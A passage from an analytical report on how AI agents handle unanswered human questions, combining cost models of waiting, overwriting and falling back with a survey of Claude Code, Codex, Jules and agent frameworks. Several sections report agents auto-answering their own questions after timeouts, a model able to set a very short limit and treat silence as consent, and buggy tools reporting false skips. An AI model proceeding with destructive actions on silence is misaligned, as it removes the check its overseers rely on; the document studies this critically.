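The effects of delay can be irreversible too. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy may be as permanent as the damage it prevents, for instance when a company buys equipment that has only one use. Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, makes the same point about greenhouse gases. Emissions stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, which favours acting early, but money spent on insulation or new engines cannot be recovered, which favours waiting.

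Suppose the shop will permanently lose a customer worth $1,000 if it stays closed for more than three hours. An agent that counts only average costs should then overwrite at three hours, because waiting another two hours would risk too much. This plan costs $150 on average, only $4 more than before. Falling back in time avoids both permanent losses and lets the company finish the move when the engineer replies.

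### When the harm has no average

The example assumes the agent knows how bad a disaster would be. Often it knows only that losses could range from a day's work to the whole business. If the harm is heavy-tailed, its average may be infinite, just as the average wait for a reply can be.

Suppose an overwrite still goes wrong 1% of the time, but when it does, the loss exceeds x dollars with probability (1 + x/20,000)^(−a). If the tail exponent a is 1.5, the average loss is $40,000, as before. If a is 1 or less, the average loss is infinite unless the loss is capped. The table gives the average cost of overwriting, including the 99% of cases in which nothing goes wrong.

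| Largest possible loss | Tail exponent 1.5 | Tail exponent 1 | Tail exponent 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $344 | $786 | $2,457 |
| $100 million | $394 | $1,703 | $27,887 |
| $10 billion | $399 | $2,624 | $282,443 |
| No limit | $400 | Infinite | Infinite |

At an exponent of 1.5, the largest possible loss hardly matters, and overwriting is cheaper than the $600 fallback whatever that loss is. At an exponent of 1, overwriting is cheaper only if the loss can't exceed about $380,000. The decision then depends on the largest possible loss, which can't be learned from an ordinary record of past overwrites.

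Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that this problem is hard to avoid. His dismal theorem concerns how much society should give up now for one more certain unit of consumption in the future. That amount is proportional to

E[e^(−ηY)]

where Y is the logarithm of future consumption, with today's consumption set to 1, and η measures aversion to risk. A catastrophe makes Y very negative and the exponential very large.

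If Y follows a normal distribution with a known spread, the average is finite, because the probability of a catastrophe falls faster than its severity grows. But people have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, which include few catastrophes or none. Allowing for the error in that estimate turns the normal distribution into one with a power-law tail. The probability of a catastrophe then falls more slowly than its severity grows, and the average is infinite. More data help, but the average remains infinite however many observations there are.

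Weitzman capped the harm in his own model, which makes the average finite. He based the cap on how much society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction, and he proved that the average grows without limit as the cap rises. Choosing a large cap therefore doesn't settle the matter, because the conclusion depends on its size, and nobody knows what that should be. The last two columns of the table have the same weakness.

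### The replies

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, accepted that the choice of distribution matters but argued that the theorem's conditions are too restrictive to cover many uncertain situations. He developed the argument in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010). Besides a heavy tail, the theorem requires the harm from losing consumption to grow without limit as consumption approaches zero, and fast enough to outweigh the falling probability. He considers that assumption absurd because it implies that society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a collision, even one in 10 to the millionth power.

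Nordhaus also collected declines in output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 and estimated a tail exponent of about 4.2. He calculated that with an exponent of 3, the theorem would apply only with a risk aversion of at least 4, which is more than economists normally observe. This is only partly reassuring, because his estimate falls to about 2.4 for declines of more than 70%. That estimate has a wide margin of error, but the tail looks heavier for the declines that matter most. The data also can't include a disaster that ended civilisation.

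His point about policy is more useful for an agent. The theorem doesn't compare alternatives, but a choice between them should depend only on how their outcomes differ. If the worst asteroids would destroy the Earth whatever anyone did, they would make the expected loss enormous but have no effect on which defence to buy. Likewise, if a corrupted backup could ruin the company whether or not the agent overwrites the records, that risk shouldn't influence the choice between overwriting and falling back.

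Pindyck removed the infinity by limiting the value of an extra unit of consumption, and found that a thin tail can then justify more spending than a heavy one. In his model, warming follows either an exponential distribution or a power law with a tail exponent of 4/3, and both give about a 10% chance of exceeding 4.5°C. With a risk aversion of 2, the expected value of an extra unit of consumption is 13 under the exponential distribution and infinite under the power law. If this value stops rising at 7°C of warming, the figures become 11.8 and 10, so the thin tail looks worse. If it stops rising at 15°C, they are about 13 and 17, so the heavy tail looks worse. Pindyck is right that a limit removes the paradox, but which tail looks worse still depends on where the limit is set, as Weitzman had warned.

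Weitzman (2009) replied in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* that he cared more about the basic idea than about the mathematics he had used to express it. He noted that Nordhaus used the same type of utility function in his own climate models. If that function gives absurd results for extreme events, the conclusions from those models are fragile too.

Later work has left the question open. *Testing the dismal theorem* estimated tail exponents from three widely used climate-economy models. The estimates from two didn't support the theorem, while those from the third supported it at low discount rates. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, concluded that there is no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis is appropriate.

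Most agents' decisions don't involve this kind of risk. Weitzman made an exception for risks that affect only one small part of what a person or society owns, because the damage is then limited. The exception usually covers a shop's database, at least for its owner. It applies less clearly if the records include other people's medical histories, because the owner's wealth doesn't limit the harm to those people.

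### When the wait has no average either

Suppose both problems occur together. Holding without a limit has an infinite expected loss because the engineer may never answer, and the average harm from a bad overwrite is also infinite. An agent that compares averages can't rank holding against overwriting.

Falling back to the old server resolves this. An agent that holds for a fixed time and then falls back loses at most $600 plus $100 for each hour of holding, or $1,400 with an eight-hour limit. Holding forever has an infinite average loss, and so does every plan with some chance of overwriting, so the agent needs to decide only how long to hold before falling back. That decision depends on the response rate, the waiting cost and the $600, but not on how much a disaster could cost.

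The loss from falling back must be limited, which depends on the preparation that makes the fallback safe. If going back to the old server could also lose the records, its average loss is infinite too. The agent can still see that falling back is safer by comparing probabilities. Suppose a failure would lead to the same distribution of losses in either case, but failure is 1% likely with overwriting and 0.01% likely with the old server. Overwriting is then 100 times as likely to cause a loss above any given size.

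The same comparison can still help when there is no fallback. Suppose every question eventually gets an answer, reply times follow the engineer's usual curve, and the harm has a tail exponent of 1. Holding until the answer comes costs more than $100,000 about once in 32,000 questions, compared with once in 600 for overwriting immediately. Overwriting is more likely than holding to cause any given loss above about $2,200, so an agent that mainly needs to avoid large losses should hold.

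The comparison reverses if 10% of questions never get an answer and the shop would go on losing money indefinitely. For any given amount, holding then has at least a 10% chance of losing more than that, while overwriting has at most a 1% chance. Overwriting is therefore better at every size of loss, and a flat ban on overwriting would force the agent to take the worse option.

The shop can't lose money forever. If it would close for good after losing $200,000, holding costs about $20,000 on average, nearly all of it from questions that nobody answers. If the harm from overwriting has a tail exponent of 1, overwriting is cheaper than holding under any plausible ceiling on the harm, even though its average cost is infinite in theory. At an exponent of 0.5, holding becomes cheaper once the harm could exceed about $50 million. An agent in this position should test its choice with several ceilings.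 The uncertainty about extreme losses matters only if the choice changes, and then a person has to decide which losses are unacceptable, preferably before the agent starts the task.

The agent may also be able to create a fallback by copying the mismatched records before overwriting them. If copying takes an hour, it costs the shop $100. If the overwrite turns out to be bad, the shop can then restore the copy instead of losing the records.

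## What do present AI agents do when nobody replies?

Most current AI agents hold or cancel when nobody replies, but some coding agents choose an answer themselves, in one case after 60 seconds. Developers rarely set a time limit based on the harm from waiting or from a wrong answer.

The problem has grown because agents now work alone for much longer. A user who leaves an agent alone for an afternoon won't see a question that comes up in the first ten minutes. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, wrote on Hacker News (as bcherny) that when Claude Code came out, its model could run unattended for less than 30 seconds before going wrong, whereas the later Opus 4.6 often ran for minutes, hours or days. This is his impression as someone who builds the product, not a measurement.

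### Coding agents that answer for the user

Claude Code pauses for a person in two situations, according to Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input*. It pauses when it needs permission to use a tool, for example to delete files, and when it has a clarifying question, such as which database to use for a new project.

In 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code so that it continued by itself if the user didn't answer its clarifying questions. Thariq, the engineer who made the question tool, explained on Hacker News that questions had been blocking long jobs unexpectedly. After complaints, he apologised for making the change the default and for leaving it out of the list of changes. "I did not really intend AskUserQuestion to be a safety gate", he wrote, but he recognised that some users had come to treat it as one. Another commenter sympathised with the original aim because they had once come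 back expecting hours of finished work and found Claude waiting for an answer to an early question. Electric Elves had already had both problems, first when it waited endlessly and then when it had a five-minute limit.

Anthropic then made holding the default again, but users can still set a time limit. *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)* (Tsukuboshi, 2026) explains that if nobody interacts with the question for the chosen time, say five minutes, Claude Code takes whichever option is already selected. Each user has to turn this on in their own settings, so a team can't impose it through a shared project.

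OpenAI's Codex can also answer its own questions. *Codex Auto-Answers Questions* (Mercer, 2026), a guide from a company that sells tools for such agents, describes questions in Codex's planning mode that are answered automatically after 60 seconds without a reply. The model can attach a time limit to a question, and when the limit expires, the program that displays the question may choose an answer. As of 31 July 2026, OpenAI offered no setting to turn this off. Users could install a short script that deleted the limit, or tell the model not to attach one, which worked for only some of them.

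The 60-second timer applies to clarifying questions, not to approvals. OpenAI's Codex asks for approval to edit files outside its workspace, for example, and always needs it to call outside tools labelled destructive. This separation protects users only if every dangerous decision is presented as an approval request. In the database example, "Should I overwrite the mismatched records?" is a clarifying question. If the agent already has permission to run commands on the database, an automatic "yes" removes the last check before it overwrites them.

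A software bug can also produce a false answer. Staff at Cursor, which makes another coding tool, confirmed such a bug in the forum thread *`AskQuestion` tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay*. If the connection dropped while a question was open, the agent could receive a message that the user had skipped it. In *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, a user who tested version 3.7.40 found that questions timed out even when he had begun typing an answer or had selected one without confirming it. An agent that receives a false report of the user's choice can't interpret the silence correctly. One user worked around this by having the agent ignore the skip message, repeat the question as ordinary text and end its turn.

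Google's coding agent Jules writes a plan before changing any code. If the user navigates away, Jules is designed to eventually approve the plan itself, according to Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback*. This is less risky than overwriting a live database, because Jules works on a copy of the user's code in a virtual machine and a bad plan mostly wastes effort.

A second agent now reviews plans that no person checks. Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) reports that this reduced task failure rates by 9.5%, but doesn't describe how the company made the comparison. A reviewing agent may notice that a plan won't work, but it can't supply a preference that the user never expressed. For users who intend to stay, Google (2025) introduced a mode in which Jules asks clarifying questions before it settles on a plan.

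### Frameworks that hold or cancel

Companies that build their own agents often use frameworks, which leave more of the decision to the developer. LangChain, which makes the LangGraph framework, says that an interrupted agent saves its state and waits indefinitely until someone resumes it.

Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* contains sample code for an agent that asks for approval before risky actions, such as deleting test data from a live database. If no decision comes within five minutes, the agent cancels the action. Developers can change the limit, and Temporal notes that an agent can also wait for days or indefinitely. The agent accepts a decision only if it includes the open question's reference number, so a late approval can't authorize a different action.

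Cancelling is safe in Temporal's sample because the agent asks before it changes anything. The shop's agent asks halfway through the move, so if it cancelled the overwrite after five minutes and ended its task, the shop would stay closed, with no agent left to reopen it.

Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* covers approvals that may take months. In one example, an agent waits seven days for someone to approve an expense claim, then reports an error and stops. In another, it schedules a reminder after four hours and contacts a manager after 24. Cloudflare's basic example processes the expense after the wait without checking that an approval arrived, although the timeout example includes that check. If a wait can end without approval, as that check suggests, a developer who copied only the basic example could pay the claim after a week of silence.

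| Agent or framework | If nobody replies | What people can change |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Holds indefinitely | The developer decides when to resume |
| Claude Code's clarifying questions | Holds indefinitely | The user can set a limit, after which the selected option applies |
| Temporal's sample | Cancels the action after five minutes | The developer can set a different limit |
| Cloudflare's timeout example | Stops with an error after seven days | The developer can set a different limit |
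| Codex's planning questions | May proceed after 60 seconds | No setting as of 31 July 2026, but users can remove the limit with a script |
| Jules's plans | Proceeds when a timer expires | The user can revise or approve the plan before then |

Devin also cancels, closing its own code changes after a week without activity. None of these defaults is a fallback like the shop's old server. A framework's maker can't know whether a particular shop still has an old server, so whoever deploys the agent has to tell it what the fallback is and when to use it.

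The products also differ in who controls the limit. In Codex, the model can set a time limit on its own question. OpenClaw, a personal AI agent, has a fixed time budget with a ten-minute approval window, which the model can't override. A model that chooses its own limit could adapt it to the situation, but it could also choose a very short one and then treat the silence as consent.

### A 60-second timer at the shop

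Suppose the agent asks the engineer its question through a tool that takes the selected option if no reply comes within 60 seconds. On the engineer's usual reply-time curve, 98% of questions are still unanswered by then. The table shows the average cost, again valuing overwriting at $2,000 and falling back at $600.

| Time limit | "Overwrite" is selected | "Go back to the old server" is selected |
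|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | $1,953 | $587 |
| 5 minutes | $1,782 | $540 |
| 10 minutes | $1,602 | $491 |

Changing the selected option saves far more than adding a few minutes to the timer. All six plans are still much worse than holding for eight hours and then falling back, which costs $156. If the tool selects whichever option the agent recommends, the agent proceeds when the timer expires on the same judgement it was too unsure of to act on before.

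### What saving an agent's state does

An agent that holds doesn't have to keep running. Temporal's software saves the agent's progress, shuts it down and restarts it when a decision arrives, so the wait uses no computing power. Claude Code has a related option that, according to *Claude Code Cheat Sheet*, pauses an unattended run so that it can resume later.

Saving the state removes only the computing part of the waiting cost. If keeping the shop's agent running costs $2 an hour, shutting it down reduces the waiting cost from $102 an hour to the $100 from the shop being closed, which lengthens the best time limit by about 11 minutes. If the shop were open and the $2 were the only cost, shutting the agent down would make the wait free, and the agent could hold indefinitely.

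A saved agent also resumes with old information. When someone approves an action in Cloudflare's system for agents that write code, the agent's program reruns from the beginning. It takes the results of completed steps from a log, then carries out the approved action. Because it doesn't repeat completed steps, it won't make the same payment twice. But if the agent counted the mismatched records on Monday and the engineer approves the overwrite on Friday, the program uses Monday's count. The agent should therefore count again before it overwrites anything.

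### Working while the question is open

An agent can also waste less time waiting by doing work that doesn't depend on the answer. *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an early test version of Codex that allowed this in September 2026. The question appears in a list on the user's screen while Codex continues with its task. The user can answer when convenient or skip it, in which case the agent gets no reply.

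If the question tool is missing, as it may be in an automated run, OpenAI instructs the model to stop and ask in the ordinary way. Otherwise the model might treat a question as asked when nobody would see it. For automated runs, Vaughan suggests that the agent choose the most conservative interpretation and leave a note in the code. This approach is closer to falling back than any default in the table.

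Suppose the database move still needs three hours of copying that the engineer's answer won't affect, and that falling back costs $600 at any point.

| What the agent does while it waits | Best time limit | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stops work, then copies after the answer | 3 h 30 min | $437 |
| Copies the unaffected data | 8 hours | $356 |

Both totals include the time the shop is closed for copying. The agent that keeps working should wait longer, because once it has finished copying, the shop can reopen as soon as an answer arrives. If the other agent gets an answer, the shop still has to stay closed for three hours, so the answer is worth only $300 more than falling back.

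The benefit shrinks if the reply does affect the work. The engineer might reply that the whole move needs a different format, and the agent would have to copy everything again. Falling back can also take more work after extra progress, since there is more to undo.

Working during a wait is useful only if the agent can take in the answer when it comes. Language models normally work in turns, so an agent in the middle of a long step may not see a reply until the step ends. In *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents*, Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues (2026) built a system in which several copies of a model run at once and can read each other's unfinished work, so one copy could continue a task while another handled a new message. They tested it on streaming video, video games and monitoring computer systems, using existing Qwen models without special training. The models could also set up and change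 these parallel processes themselves, although not yet reliably. These applications involve input that keeps arriving, so they did not test waiting for a person who may never reply.

### What developers tell their models

Anthropic recommends this way of working in its constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to the January 2026 version, stopping for human input can waste a lot of time on long tasks, so Claude should look for ways around this, such as finding a way to ask someone, making its choices clear and reversible, and continuing with useful work in the meantime. Anthropic also asks for special caution before destructive actions, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay.

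OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, puts more weight on agreeing limits in advance. In the September 2025 version, OpenAI asks agents to stay within an agreed scope, which includes when they must pause for approval. It also calls for a shutdown timer so that an agent doesn't run indefinitely without renewed permission.

Both documents are compatible with holding for a while and then falling back, but neither gives a method for choosing how long to hold. They also guide only the model, while the software around it may control the timer. If that software reports "yes" on behalf of an absent user, a model that follows its instructions perfectly can still overwrite the records.

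### Tests of models that wait

Researchers have tested whether models can learn how long a computer takes, which is an easier problem. She, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Wait*, had four language models manage jobs on a simulated group of servers. After starting a job, the model chose how long to sleep before checking whether the job had finished. The three kinds of job took 35, 45 and 55 seconds on average. She and colleagues scored each attempt as

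score = (number of checks) × e^(delay / job time)

where the delay is the time between the end of the job and the check that confirmed it. Lower scores are better. A second check doubles the score, and so does confirming the result late by 69% of the job's duration.

Each model had twelve rounds, and the prompt included its number of checks and total time from the previous round. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 began with long waits and quickly shortened them. GPT-5.1 estimated the times well from the start and improved little. Qwen3-next always slept for 60 seconds, which scored well only because that happened to be long enough for these jobs. As the researchers acknowledge, the improvement is weaker evidence of learning than it seems, because the prompt told the models to start with a cautious wait and gradually reduce it.

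The simulated delays were also much more regular than people's replies. She and colleagues drew them from gamma distributions, which are not heavy-tailed. (The earlier mixture of engineers used a gamma distribution for reply rates, not waiting times.) Before the researchers cut off the extremes, about one job in 5,700 would take more than twice its average time, compared with one question in 11 on the engineer's curve. An overdue job was therefore probably about to finish, unlike an overdue answer from the engineer. Every job also finished eventually, and the models could not give up.

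No published test seems to measure what models do when a person they have asked for approval stays silent. A researcher could turn the database example into one by giving a model the costs and the engineer's past reply times, running a simulated clock and recording when the model stops waiting. If the waiting cost fell from $100 an hour to $10, the best limit would rise from eight hours to 89, so a model that stopped waiting after five minutes in both cases would not be taking the costs into account. In another version, the software could report the silence as a skipped question, as Cursor's did, to test whether the model treats a missing answer as permission to overwrite.
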